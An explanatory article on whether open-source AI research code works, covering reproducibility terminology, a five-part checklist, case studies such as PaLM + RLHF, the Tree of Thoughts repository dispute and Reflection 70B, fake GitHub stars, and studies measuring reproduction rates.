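# Reproducibility and review of open-source AI research code

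## What does it mean for AI research code to work?

Research code consists of the programs behind a published scientific result. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers usually describe a new method in a paper, and many also put the code on a public website, where anyone can read and run it. Other programmers write their own versions of methods using only the paper. Readers often take all this code as evidence of what AI can do, and some of it deserves that trust. To find out which code does, researchers study reproducibility, meaning whether other people can obtain a reported result again, and use code review, in which someone other than the programmer reads and tests a program.

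The claim that AI research code "works" is ambiguous. A program can run without errors and still compute something different from what the paper describes. It can also reproduce the published score exactly, even though that score came from a comparison that was unfair to the older method.

### The parts of research code

Most current AI systems are machine-learning models. Their behaviour comes from numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples, and only indirectly from rules that a programmer wrote. The code behind a paper about such a model has four main parts. Data preparation code cleans the raw data and splits it into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which the researchers hold back for scoring. Model code defines the architecture, the sequence of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. Training code repeatedly feeds examples to the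 model, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Evaluation code runs the trained model on the test set and computes the score.

A small change in any of these parts can change the result. *REFORMS*, a set of recommendations for scientists who use machine learning, warns that reordering the data preparation steps can greatly alter outcomes. It cites pre-term birth prediction, where researchers added extra examples of the rare cases before separating training data from test data, which led to widespread errors. Evaluation is just as sensitive to small choices, such as whether "Paris, France" counts as correct when the answer key has "Paris". Papers seldom report these details, so Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020), a guide from a website that linked papers to their code, asks authors to include the exact evaluation program.

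A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The Open Source Initiative describes them as "learned parameters that overlay the model architecture". Before training, they are typically random, so the model's output is noise. Someone who downloads code without weights must still find the data, pay for the computing and train the model before the program can do its task. This is the case with *PaLM RLHF*, a repository for building a ChatGPT-like system, whose README includes the sentence "There is no trained model."

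When researchers release a model's weights without its training code, anyone can run the model and confirm its score, but outsiders can't see how the weights were produced or check whether the training code would produce them. Releasing the weights is still useful because it lets others check the score without repeating the training, which can be very expensive. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of $1 million to $3.2 million for reproducing one large language model.

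Many releases are far from complete. Semmelrock and colleagues note that authors sometimes share only skeleton code that nobody can run. They want releases to include the code for preparing data, choosing settings and running the older methods used for comparison.

### Repositories, and who wrote the code

Most public research code sits in repositories on the website GitHub. A repository is roughly a project's folder and the history of every file in it. The GitHub glossary calls each recorded change a commit. Each commit has its own identifier, so an author can state exactly which version of the code produced a number. The README is the text file that visitors usually see first. A fork is a personal copy of someone else's repository, which its owner can change without affecting the original. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository to report a fault, ask a question or suggest an improvement.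 A pull request proposes a specific change to the files, and the maintainers, who manage the repository, decide whether to accept it.

Stars are the figure that people quote most. A star is a bookmark and a sign of appreciation, according to GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars*, and many of the site's rankings depend on the count. Users can star a repository without running its code. However, Papers with Code found that more complete repositories tended to have more stars. In its sample from NeurIPS 2019, a large machine-learning conference, repositories with all five items on its checklist had a median of 196 stars and a mean of 2,664. The mean is much higher because of a few very popular repositories, such as PyTorch, a general-purpose library that had 36,549 stars at the time. Most of those stars can have had little to do with any single paper. An unanswered issue from a user who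 could not obtain the published score is more useful than the star count for deciding whether to trust a result.

An implementation is official if the people who developed a method released the code, and unofficial if someone else did. It is not always obvious which kind a reader has found. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), which attempted to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers, counted code as original if it explicitly mentioned being part of the study or if its maintainer was one of the paper's authors. This rule establishes little beyond who wrote the code. In five cases, the authors had released the method but not the experiments, and in three, the reproducers could not tell which version of the code the authors had used.

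A reference implementation is the version, official or unofficial, that other people copy or compare against. It becomes the reference through use, whether or not anyone has tested it. People may have chosen it because it appeared first or was the easiest to install.

### The paper as advertising

The case for publishing research code is older than modern AI. Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist whose field makes images of what lies underground, saw the software that made an image as the product of the research, because other people could apply it to new data. In *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, Buckheit and Donoho (1995) turned this into a slogan: an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and the scholarship itself is the complete software environment with the instructions that generated the figures. They likened publishing a figure without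 its software to announcing a theorem without the proof. In a 2009 review, Donoho and four colleagues put the requirement more broadly, asking for all details of a computation, "code and data", in a form that others can conveniently access.

Buckheit and Donoho argued largely from their own embarrassments. In one story, which combines two real incidents, a reader asks an author for the settings behind an attractive picture, and the author admits to having forgotten them. In another, a student keeps telling a professor that an idea "doesn't work". The idea may be wrong, but the student's program may instead have a mistake in it, or the student may have run it with bad settings or plotted the wrong thing. The professor can't tell which by talking to the student and has to look at the program. A high score can likewise come from a sound idea, a bug, lucky settings or a flattering choice of what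 to report, but people have much less reason to investigate a good result.

In *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, Plesser (2018) recounts that Chris Drummond argued in 2009 against concentrating on collecting materials so that others could re-run an experiment. Plesser answers that the materials are useful when the re-run fails, because they let someone find out why. This seems right, and the argument is stronger for AI, where a paper can leave out dozens of choices that affect the score.

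### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Researchers use three terms for getting a result again, but they disagree on what the terms mean. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a widely used set of definitions. *KheOps* (2023), a paper on experiments that run across networked computers, prints them in full. "Artifacts" here are the code, data, weights, logs and other things that researchers release with a paper so that others can check it.

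| ACM term | Team | Experimental setup | What it means for a computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same | Same | Researchers can reliably repeat their own computation |
| Reproducibility | Different | Same | An independent group gets the same result with the authors' artifacts |
| Replicability | Different | Different | An independent group gets the same result with artifacts that it developed entirely by itself |

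In each case the result has to agree "with stated precision", so whoever does the checking must say how close is close enough.

Until 2020, ACM used "reproduce" and "replicate" the opposite way from Claerbout, for whom reproducing meant running the same software on the same data and replicating meant writing new software from the published description. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it swapped the terms because the National Information Standards Organization had recommended matching the usage of other sciences. The change took effect on 15 May 2020, and badges that ACM put on papers before then keep their old meanings.

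ACM's definitions still differ from those of the US National Academies. Both tie reproducibility to the original data and code, but the Academies reserve replicability for studies that collect new data, as *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports. So a programmer who rewrites a method from the paper and runs it on the original test questions has done a replication by ACM's definition but not by the Academies'. Within machine learning, *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) finds that authors use the same terms for different concepts. Gundersen and colleagues subtitle their paper "A Replication Study" but count how many articles they "reproduced".

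The safest habit is to say what people did. A writer can use "reproduction" for any attempt to obtain the reported result again, as long as the writer says whether it used the authors' code or code rewritten from the paper. The writer can then keep "replication" for a test of the same claim with new data or a new experimental design.

### Five checks

None of these words covers everything people mean when they say that code works. It helps to split the claim into five parts, each needing its own evidence.

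1. *The code runs.* Someone other than the author installs it on another machine, follows the instructions and reaches the end without a crash.
2. *It matches the described method.* Someone reads the code against the paper, step by step, and tests that the parts compute what the paper's text and equations require.
3. *It gives the reported result.* An outsider obtains the published score within a tolerance fixed beforehand, using a known version of the code and data.
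4. *The gain survives a fair comparison.* The new method still beats the baseline, which is the existing method or the untreated model, when both get the same data, the same computing budget and equal care over settings.
5. *It works for others on new inputs.* People with no part in the research use it on material that the author did not choose, and they count the failures as well as the successes.

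The first check is whether the code builds, meaning that a computer can turn the source text into a runnable program. This check takes the least effort, and researchers can apply it to many papers at once. For *Repeatability in Computer Science*, a team looked for the code behind 601 papers on computer systems and tested whether it would build. The team called this "weak repeatability", which is a fair name because code with a wrong formula can still build.

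Code can match its paper and still miss the published score, perhaps because the paper leaves out a setting or because the score came from an earlier version of the code. Code can also give the reported result without implementing the paper's method, as when a script copies the results table out of a saved file. Reviewers of computer systems research guard against this in the rules on their site, sysartifacts. The rules require documented scripts that people can match to the paper's claims, since "merely producing the right output is not enough".

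The third check also requires deciding what counts as the same result, because identical code can give different scores between runs. Gundersen and colleagues sorted outcomes into identical, consistent and failed. An outcome is consistent if the numbers differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion.

Reproducing the authors' number doesn't help with the fourth check, because if the authors tuned their own method more than the baseline, a faithful re-run repeats the unfair comparison. Claerbout wrote that a clerk could judge whether computational research was reproducible. A clerk could manage the first check and most of the third, but comparing code with a paper or deciding what a fair baseline would be takes someone who knows the field.

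The fifth check is whether the program is a working system or only a demonstration. A demonstration shows that the program gave a good output at least once, under conditions its author chose. If a program answers 30% of questions correctly, an author who tries twenty questions can expect about six good answers, which is plenty of genuine examples for a README or a video. A working system does what its author claims when other people run it on their own inputs. Beating the baseline fairly on a benchmark does not establish this, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and users bring different tasks. A working system can also serve its users well without being any better than the method it was meant to replace.

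### One repository, five checks

In an invented example, a team releases a method for answering questions about rental contracts. A language model answers, then rereads the contract and corrects itself. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the team reports 90% accuracy (180 correct) with the method and 80% (160 correct) for the same model without rereading.

An outside programmer follows the README, and the program crashes because a library it depends on has changed. She installs the older version of the library, and the program gets through all 200 questions. The code runs, but the README needs a line specifying that version.

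Next she compares the code with the paper. The paper describes one rereading, but the code allows up to five and stops when two answers in a row agree. She opens an issue, and the authors reply that they forgot to describe this, then correct the paper. The mismatch would have been much worse if the loop had stopped when an answer agreed with the answer key. The program would still have run, and its higher score would have been meaningless.

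She now runs it with the authors' seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and gets 180. Four other seeds give 175, 177, 178 and 180. The five runs average 178, or 89%. She had decided in advance to accept anything within two points of the published figure, so she counts the reported result as reproduced.

The comparison is unfair because the baseline had one attempt at each question and a bare prompt, while the new method had up to six attempts and two solved examples to imitate. She gives the baseline the same two examples and six attempts, and takes its most frequent answer. It now gets 176, which cuts the new method's lead from 20 questions to 2. In a run where the new method got 178, there are 14 questions that only one of the two programs answered correctly, 8 by the new method and 6 by the baseline. If a fair coin decided each of those 14 questions, the new method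 would do at least this well about four times in ten. Most of the reported gain came from the extra attempts and the examples, and there is no good evidence that rereading added anything.

Finally, a housing charity tries the program on 200 questions about its own clients' contracts. The program answers 124 correctly, or 62%. Many of the errors involve contracts longer than any in the benchmark. The program drops the last pages of these contracts without warning. The charity cannot use the program, even though the reported accuracy of 90% is still correct for the original 200 questions.

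## How do untested implementations become evidence of capability?

The charity in that example found the program's faults by running it and counting the errors. Most people who hear about research code never do either. They rely on a description, which can reach a large audience before anyone has tested the code.

The process usually starts in the README, where the developer explains what the code is for. Readers who like the description star the repository. Stars move it up search results and lists of popular projects, which bring more readers and more stars. Journalists and bloggers find it there, other sites shorten and repeat what they write, and eventually someone cites the project as an example of what AI can now do. Researchers also often use star counts to pick the projects they study, according to *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024).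 Everyone involved can be acting in good faith, assuming that somebody earlier ran the code.

### PaLM + RLHF: an alternative to ChatGPT with no model

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but kept its code and weights private, and people soon wanted a version they could run themselves. In December Philip Wang, a developer known for reimplementing unreleased systems such as Meta's video generator Make-A-Video, published PaLM + RLHF. It contained code for a model with the design of PaLM, a large language model that Google had described in a paper, and for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The training program then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly.

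His README stated that there was no trained model, and Slashdot's digest of the news coverage, *Other Software Projects Are Now Trying to Replicate ChatGPT*, described the project as still "a work in progress".

The press coverage was more excited. TechCrunch's article from that month, *There’s now an open source alternative to ChatGPT*, opened by announcing the arrival of the "first open source equivalent" of ChatGPT, though the same sentence warned that readers would have trouble running it. The second paragraph said the model "behaves similarly to ChatGPT" and could do nearly all the same tasks, such as drafting emails. The article did not say until the third paragraph that the model had no pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

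The second and third paragraphs can't both describe what Wang released, because an untrained model can't draft an email. The model that might behave like ChatGPT did not exist yet. Somebody could perhaps produce it later with a great deal of text and computing power, if the code was correct and the training went well. Nobody could run the third or fifth check in December 2022, because there was no trained model to test.

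TechRadar's *This open source ChatGPT alternative isn't for everyone* was more careful. It credited the tool with ChatGPT's abilities only "in theory" and told users that they would have to collect the text and supply the hardware themselves. Even that claim was too generous because it assumed that Wang's code had no serious mistakes and that OpenAI's published descriptions were complete enough to copy, and nobody had shown either.

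The claim became stronger as other sites repeated it. The trade magazine Open Source For You said the program "functions similarly to ChatGPT", and compared PaLM's 540 billion parameters with about 175 billion for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. The 540 billion figure was for Google's own trained model, which Google had not released. Anyone with the code could choose the size of an untrained model by editing a few settings, so the comparison was no evidence of what the program could do. On the programmers' site DEV, *Introducing PaLM + RLHF*, by ayka.code, presented the program as the open-source alternative for people shut out by ChatGPT's closed code.

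Readers could settle this case without an expert, because the answer to the main question is in the README. The facts were also in the TechCrunch article, after its opening. But people mostly repeat headlines, and "alternative to ChatGPT" fits in a headline much better than an explanation that the project is code for training an alternative, which is expensive to do.

### Tree of Thoughts: what the paper measured

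The second case involves a real result and two repositories. In May 2023 Shunyu Yao, a PhD student at Princeton University, and six colleagues published a paper on a method called Tree of Thoughts. A language model normally writes out its reasoning in a single pass, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. With Tree of Thoughts, a program prompts the model for several possible next steps, prompts it again to rate how promising each one looks, then keeps the best and continues from those.

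One of the paper's three tests was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The authors' README gives an example with 4, 5, 6 and 10. The model first subtracts 4 from 10 to get 6, which leaves 5, 6 and 6. It then multiplies 5 by 6 to get 30 and subtracts the remaining 6. In the authors' settings for this puzzle, the program has the model rate each candidate position three times and keeps the best five after every step.

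*Tree of Thoughts*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the researchers' report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, solved 4% of the puzzles when it reasoned in a single chain and 74% with the tree search. The researchers ran that experiment in a notebook, an informal document that mixes code and output. When they repeated it later for their public code, they got 69%. *Official Repo of Tree of Thoughts (ToT)*, the README from Princeton University's language research group, Princeton NLP, discloses the lower score and attributes it to randomness in GPT-4's answers. The explanation is plausible, because the log for the new run covers only about a hundred puzzles, and the five-point drop is small beside the 70-point gain. The researchers also released logs of the model's attempts, so readers can examine individual successes and failures.

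The gain is large, but it is for one model on one kind of arithmetic puzzle. The tree search also calls the model many more times than the older single-chain method, so a fair comparison would have to give both methods the same number of calls.

### An unofficial repository takes the lead

Within days, another developer, Kye Gomez, had published an unofficial implementation. His one-line description of the repository advertised a version that "Elevates Model Reasoning by atleast 70%". The number probably comes from the paper's result for GPT-4 on one puzzle, since 74 minus 4 is 70, but Gomez presented it as a minimum gain in reasoning generally, for whatever model the user connected. Further down the same README, which survives in a fork, arpg's *Tree of Thoughts*, the gain is "up to 70%", a maximum, and users can "experience superintelligence".

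The sample code in that README doesn't test any of this. A comment in it gives instructions for matching the paper's results "or even better", but the sample calls GPT-3.5, which was weaker than GPT-4. Another sample uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The program prompts GPT-2 to rate a line of reasoning between 0 and 1, tries to convert the reply to a number, and records a zero if it can't. In that sample, however, the text it tries to convert starts with a copy of the question, so the conversion fails every time and every line of reasoning scores zero. The search therefore can't distinguish good steps from bad ones and no longer implements the paper's method.

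The README also contains no scores for Gomez's own code. Gomez himself opened one of the repository's first issues, titled "Evaluations from Paper". The later README still listed evaluation tests as future work, and the description still included the 70% figure.

The unofficial repository became popular anyway. On 22 May 2023, Tech Garden's daily list of popular projects, *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023), ranked it first, with 237 stars. Yao and his colleagues had created the official repository five days earlier. By 12 June, the unofficial one had about 2,500 stars, according to Yao.

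Meanwhile, its users were filing complaints, whose titles are listed in Ecosyste.ms' *kyegomez/tree-of-thoughts issues and pull requests*. Many concern the first of the five checks, whether the code runs. In issue 53, a user reported that Python could not import the class connecting the program to OpenAI's models, and issue 60 is titled "Does example.py actually work?" Issue 34, "This is not tree-of-thoughts framework from the paper..", concerns the second check. FoobarProtocol later opened issue 77, "Fake Implementation and Broken". The titles show what bothered people but don't establish who was right. Broken imports are common in young projects and often quick to fix, but fixing them would not correct a mismatch with the paper.

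Yao's own first request, in issue 54, was for a link to the official code. He then asked for the link to go at the top of the README (56) and for the removal of a figure taken from the paper (57), while another user asked Gomez to acknowledge the original authors (55). Yao also proposed two edits to the README (58 and 59), the second of which would have added "a disclaimer about reproducibility". The index lists all six entries as closed, which can mean that Gomez either accepted or declined a request. The figures were removed, as Yao later acknowledged, and the README in the fork has a link labelled "Author's implementation" and a note thanking all seven authors by name.

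### The dispute, and where the repositories stand

Yao's group at first said only, in Princeton NLP's README, that Gomez's repository was "NOT the official implementation". In a later version, they wrote that his code "CANNOT replicate paper results", passed on reports that it doesn't run properly and that ChatGPT probably wrote it, and accused Gomez of refusing, for his own benefit, to link to official implementations. They were concerned because, they wrote, searches on Google and GitHub led to his repository by default, since it had more stars. They asked readers to remove their stars from it and star the official one instead. These accusations come from one party to the dispute.

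Gomez replied in another forum, a dispute over a package name on PyPI, the public catalogue from which Python programmers install most shared code. He had registered the name "tree-of-thoughts", and the authors' package is called "tree-of-thoughts-llm", so someone who guesses the name gets Gomez's code. In June 2023 Yao asked PyPI to transfer the name. Yao (2023), in *PEP 541 Request*, wrote that the existing package was "non-functional" and misled users, and that a language model seemed to have written it. Gomez asked what "definitive proof" Yao had that a language model wrote the code or that it didn't work. He later wrote that he had published his package before the authors had any code, and that no copyright or trademark prevented him from using the name. In September 2024 someone handling the requests told them it was the wrong place for an infringement claim and gave them an email address.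 The request closed in April 2025 without a transfer.

FoobarProtocol, who had called the implementation fake, also opened issue 78 to ask for clarity about the claims of Yao, the Princeton author. At least one critic of the code was apparently unwilling to accept Yao's claims on trust either.

There is little evidence of who was first. Ecosyste.ms' *princeton-nlp/tree-of-thought-llm* dates the official repository to 17 May 2023, but a repository can exist before its owner puts code in it. Being first would not make the code correct either. Gomez had a point about the accusation that ChatGPT wrote the code, because whoever makes that accusation should be able to support it. But he advertised a gain of at least 70%, so he should have shown a run that produced it. He could have answered Yao better with a log of a hundred puzzles than with any argument about trademarks.

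The official repository eventually overtook Gomez's unofficial one in stars. It had 4,895 in December 2024 and 5,843 in a later count by SourcePulse (*tree-of-thought-llm by princeton-nlp*). Gomez's had 4,576 in May 2026, had gained only three in the previous month, and was last changed in July 2025, according to beam's *Is kyegomez/tree-of-thoughts still actively maintained?* (2026). Beam's profile of the project, *kyegomez/tree-of-thoughts*, still includes the words "atleast 70%". The repository keeps thousands of stars from 2023, although its code has changed a great deal since then.

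Directories that summarise repositories now repeat the claim. SourcePulse's *tree-of-thoughts by kyegomez* lists the main benefit as an improvement in reasoning "claimed to be at least 70%". It describes the repository's thanks to researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind as a sign of "a strong academic foundation", although the paper's lead author had spent months trying to separate his work from this project. It also lists breadth-first search, which examines all the options at one step before moving to the next, as something still to do. The paper's Game of 24 experiments used breadth-first search, so that version of the code lacked the procedure that produced the 74% success rate.

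OpenMythos, a later project by Gomez, resembles PaLM + RLHF in that its developer labeled it clearly and other people dropped the label. It is his guess at the design of Claude Mythos, whose architecture Anthropic had not published. His disclaimer, which an outside review of the code, *Architecture Verified, Mythology Intact*, calls blunt, describes a reconstruction "based solely on publicly available research and speculation". By November 2026 the repository had 14,900 stars and a single contributor. Trendshift's *kyegomez/OpenMythos* (2026) collects social media posts about the project. One from June claims that Anthropic had never released Mythos and that the open-source community "built it anyway". Another praises the project's ready-made configurations for up to a trillion parameters, but a programmer can write such configurations without training a model.

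### Reflection 70B: a model that outsiders could test

The claims about Reflection 70B were discredited within a week, largely because people could test the model. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI writing company HyperWrite, announced it as "the world's top open-source model". Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, quotes him as saying that it beat GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, on every benchmark tested. His team had further trained Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta had released, to draft an answer, look for mistakes and write a corrected version. Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection* reports that the claimed scores included more than 99% on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

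Shumer gave much of the credit to synthetic training data from the start-up Glaive. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* says he was also an investor in Glaive and disclosed this only later, describing the amount as small.

The Decoder (2024) reported at the launch that the team had searched the training data for overlap with the test sets, using a tool built for the purpose. This was a sensible precaution, because a model that has seen the test questions during training can recite the answers. But the check only addresses leaked questions. If the scoring program counts wrong answers as right, the score will be too high even when the training data is clean.

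Outsiders who tested the model did not get Shumer's numbers. Five days after the announcement he wrote, "I got ahead of myself", and apologised. According to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, also admitted that the advertised scores had not been reproducible, but neither man could yet explain why. Chaudhary's post-mortem took nearly a month. In it he reported that a bug in the initial code had raised several results above those in his new tests, and he still could not reproduce all of the announced scores. He also released materials so that others could test the model and the training process. The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reported that Shumer accepted that the model had not reached the reported benchmarks and planned to keep working on the idea.

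A second argument was about which model people had been testing. As well as releasing weights, Shumer offered online access to a privately hosted version. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gileneo declared in *Report* that the benchmarks were "not real". Another user objected that this conclusion rested on a faulty setup that nobody could reproduce, and that anyone could run the weights. The reply was that the setup had only forwarded questions to Shumer's private service, which passed them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As evidence, critics cited how the service split up text and how it answered questions about itself. The posts don't settle the matter, but testing the weights is good advice, because other people can retest a downloaded file, while a score obtained through someone else's server is evidence only about whatever is running there.

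Outside checks worked quickly here because the weights were public, the benchmarks were standard, and the claim was dramatic enough that many people wanted to test it. A project that claims a modest gain on an obscure task attracts far fewer volunteers. The post-mortem also shows how much harder it is to explain a bad result than to detect one. Outsiders needed days to find that the numbers were off, while someone with inside access needed weeks to explain why.

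### Stars as evidence, and fake stars

Earlier studies that He and colleagues review found only a moderate correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its actual use. But developers use stars to choose software, and venture capital firms treat them as a sign that a product is viable, so having more of them can be worth money. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Some developers trade stars or give presents to people who star their project. GitHub forbids all of these practices.

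To estimate the scale of star selling, the team built a program called StarScout and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars. It searches for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day and is never active again. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories in which every repository receives stars from 25 or more of those accounts within 30 days. The team reasoned that sellers promise delivery by a certain date, so they need either throwaway accounts or accounts that repeatedly act together.

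StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 repositories as suspected fakes. Many of these repositories had probably not bought any, because sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The team therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes exceeded 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of the stars gained. This left 18,617 repositories, with 3.81 million suspected fake stars from about 301,000 accounts. In July 2024, the peak month, these repositories made up 16.66% of all those that gained 50 or more stars.

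The team couldn't directly observe whether a star had been bought, so they tested StarScout indirectly. It found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed. By January 2025, GitHub or the owners had deleted 90% of the repositories StarScout flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample. These results are good evidence that StarScout finds something suspicious, but weaker evidence about any one repository. They are even weaker evidence about AI projects, because most of the deleted repositories had names suggesting pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or video game cheats.

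AI projects were nevertheless one of the largest groups among the repositories that were still online. The team classified 580 of these by hand, and 96 (17%) were AI and language-model projects, many of them start-up products or code for academic papers. Of the 78 flagged repositories that had reached GitHub's Trending page, 25 were AI projects, more than in any other category. Scaling up from the sample gives very roughly 280 AI repositories online with suspected campaigns. That is a small fraction of the AI code on GitHub, although the method would miss anyone who bought fewer than 50 stars.

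Buying stars doesn't seem to work for long. In the team's statistical model, 1% more fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and slightly fewer after that. By comparison, 1% more real stars went with 0.36% more the next month. The team warns that the link may not be causal, since a maintainer short-sighted enough to buy stars may also write software that people don't want. The cut-off of 50 for the team's list was a judgement call, and even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, about 180 repositories on the list would be there by mistake. The team therefore avoids naming individual projects unless they are obviously malicious.

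Fake stars are a smaller problem for judging AI research code than real stars given by mistake. Yao complained that 2,500 people had starred the wrong repository by mistake, but he never accused Gomez of buying stars. StarScout would not flag these people, because they were ordinary users who had read a README and believed it.

### The cost of believing too much, and too little

Untested code first causes trouble for the people who try to use it. More than thirty of the first 96 entries on Gomez's issue list have titles about an error or a failed installation. Several other people submitted fixes for wrong arguments, bad indentation or broken imports. Some of that work went into making an example run, though the project had published no evidence that the example was worth running.

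Buyers and investors can lose more. A company that picks a component by its stars may build a product on something nobody has tested. Direct exposure to fake stars is small so far. A security firm that worked with He and colleagues raised alerts for 283 of about two million customer software inventories. Investors face a different problem, because a start-up can have genuine stars, a working demonstration and favourable press without any independent test. The stars and the press may both come from people who saw the demonstration, so the three are not necessarily separate pieces of evidence.

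Untested implementations can mislead policymakers about who has a capability. The code described in December 2022 as a free equivalent of ChatGPT came without a trained model, and training was the expensive part. Someone who read that description could reasonably have concluded that anyone with a laptop already had the technology. This mistake matters because the appropriate rules depend on whether everyone has a capability or only a few companies do.

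Authors lose credit when readers use someone else's implementation of their method, and their reputation can suffer too. A user who installed the unofficial Tree of Thoughts, hit an import error and gave up might easily have decided that the method was hype. That user would have been wrong, since the authors' code still got 69% on a puzzle where a single chain of reasoning got 4%.

It is also easy in all three cases to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real capability because one demonstration of it was hollow. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot trained with human feedback whose weights people could download. The lack of a model in PaLM + RLHF could have led people to think such open alternatives to ChatGPT were unrealistic. Two days after Shumer's apology, OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length and catch its own mistakes before answering,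 and did far better than GPT-4o on hard mathematics. The collapse of Reflection 70B could have led people to dismiss the idea of training a model to check its own reasoning.

How much a failure counts against a method depends on whether the program tested the method. If a faithful implementation shows no gain over a fair baseline, that casts doubt on the method. A crash on import or a missing trained model is a reason to ignore the repository, but it barely changes the evidence about the method.

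## How often does released code reproduce the published result?

Reflection 70B and the unofficial Tree of Thoughts became famous because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to ordinary research code. To learn how common failure is, researchers try to reproduce a sample of papers by hand and count the successes. The work is slow, so most samples are small. Published success rates in AI range from 25% to 86%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team attempted and counted as success.

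### Rewriting 255 methods from the paper alone

The largest of these studies, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), covers 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Its data come from notes Raff kept while building a library of machine-learning methods, and he first tried to implement the papers between 2012 and 2017. He wrote all the code himself and excluded any paper whose released code he had seen before succeeding. The study therefore tests whether a paper contains enough information to rebuild the method, not how often released code works.

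He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper reported a very large speed-up, he required only the same order of magnitude, so 300 times faster was close enough to a published figure of 700. If a paper ranked several methods, about 90% of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. By these rules, he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

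He reproduced 92 of the 136 papers with released code (68%) and 70 of the 119 without it (59%). The gap is small enough to be chance, which is not surprising because he wasn't using the code. Hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training begins, made a much larger difference. He reproduced 138 of the 192 papers that fully specified them (72%), but only 21 of the 55 that did not (38%). He reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a cluster of computers, although he had some access to one. The year of publication had no detectable effect.

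Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the other 24. Overall, he reproduced 46% of the 50, compared with 68% of the papers whose authors he didn't contact, presumably because he wrote mostly when he was stuck. Gundersen and colleagues describe the result as an increase from 63.5% to 84% after contacting authors, but the 84% covers only the papers whose authors replied.

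An author's reply can supply a detail that the paper left out. Duan (2025), in *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, surveyed seven papers on recognising AI-generated images and found reports of mismatched results for four. Discussion with the authors explained three of these mismatches. In one case, the people re-running the method had prepared the images differently from the authors. But authors who answer email may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have made him try harder.

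His overall rate depends heavily on who did the work. Many of the methods were well known and had lecture notes to help, and he chose topics that interested him. Gundersen and colleagues argue that practice on similar methods made each new one easier, so 63.5% is probably too high for machine learning in general. His patience also raised the rate. His longest successful effort took four and a half years, on and off, and a team with a one-week limit would have recorded that paper as a failure. He therefore suggests measuring how long a paper takes to reproduce and what resources it takes, instead of classifying it as reproducible or not.

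### Running the code that authors release

In *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) tested code from EMNLP 2021, a large conference on language processing where 723 of more than 1,300 papers linked to code. They picked eight of the 723 at random, followed the authors' instructions within fixed limits on time and computing, and asked the authors for help when they got stuck. They reproduced the results of two of the eight papers (25%).

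That rate looks bad even though the standard was lenient. The team counted an attempt as successful if it produced "any results". One of the two successes was ReasonBERT, a language model. One version had a published score of 33.2 on a question-answering test, but the re-run gave 5.8, almost the same as it gave for the older model BERT. A second version fell from 41.3 to 34.8. The test used a sample of only 16, and the team attributes the differences to the small dataset and the random seed. Still, none of the five scores they re-ran on this test came within 10% of the published value. The other success came much closer, with 87.7% accuracy against a published 90.5%, although the team trained that model for one pass through the data instead of the recommended 200.

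One of the six failures might also have become a success. Its authors sent a fix that other users said worked, but it arrived too late for the team to test. The eight papers would give one success with a 10% tolerance, and might give three with the original criterion and more time. The rate could thus be anywhere from 13% to 38%, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty about whether eight papers represent the field.

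*Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics* (Wieling, Rawee and van Noord, 2018), an earlier study with the same main title, came close to the published results for six out of ten language-processing papers using the original code and data. With samples this small, the difference between 60% and 25% could easily be chance.

### Seven papers with code, fifteen without

The most influential figures come from a replication study by Gundersen and colleagues. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight that would have required new data or special hardware. Of the remaining 22, seven had public code and data. The other 15 had only public data, so the team wrote the code from the paper's description. The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact any authors.

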